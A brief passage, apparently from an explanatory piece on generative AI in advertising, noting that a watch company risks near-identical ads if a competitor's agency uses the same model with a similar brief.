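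A watch company may want a polished picture anyway. It has more reason to worry if a competitor's agency uses the same model with a similar brief, because the two advertisements could look much alike.
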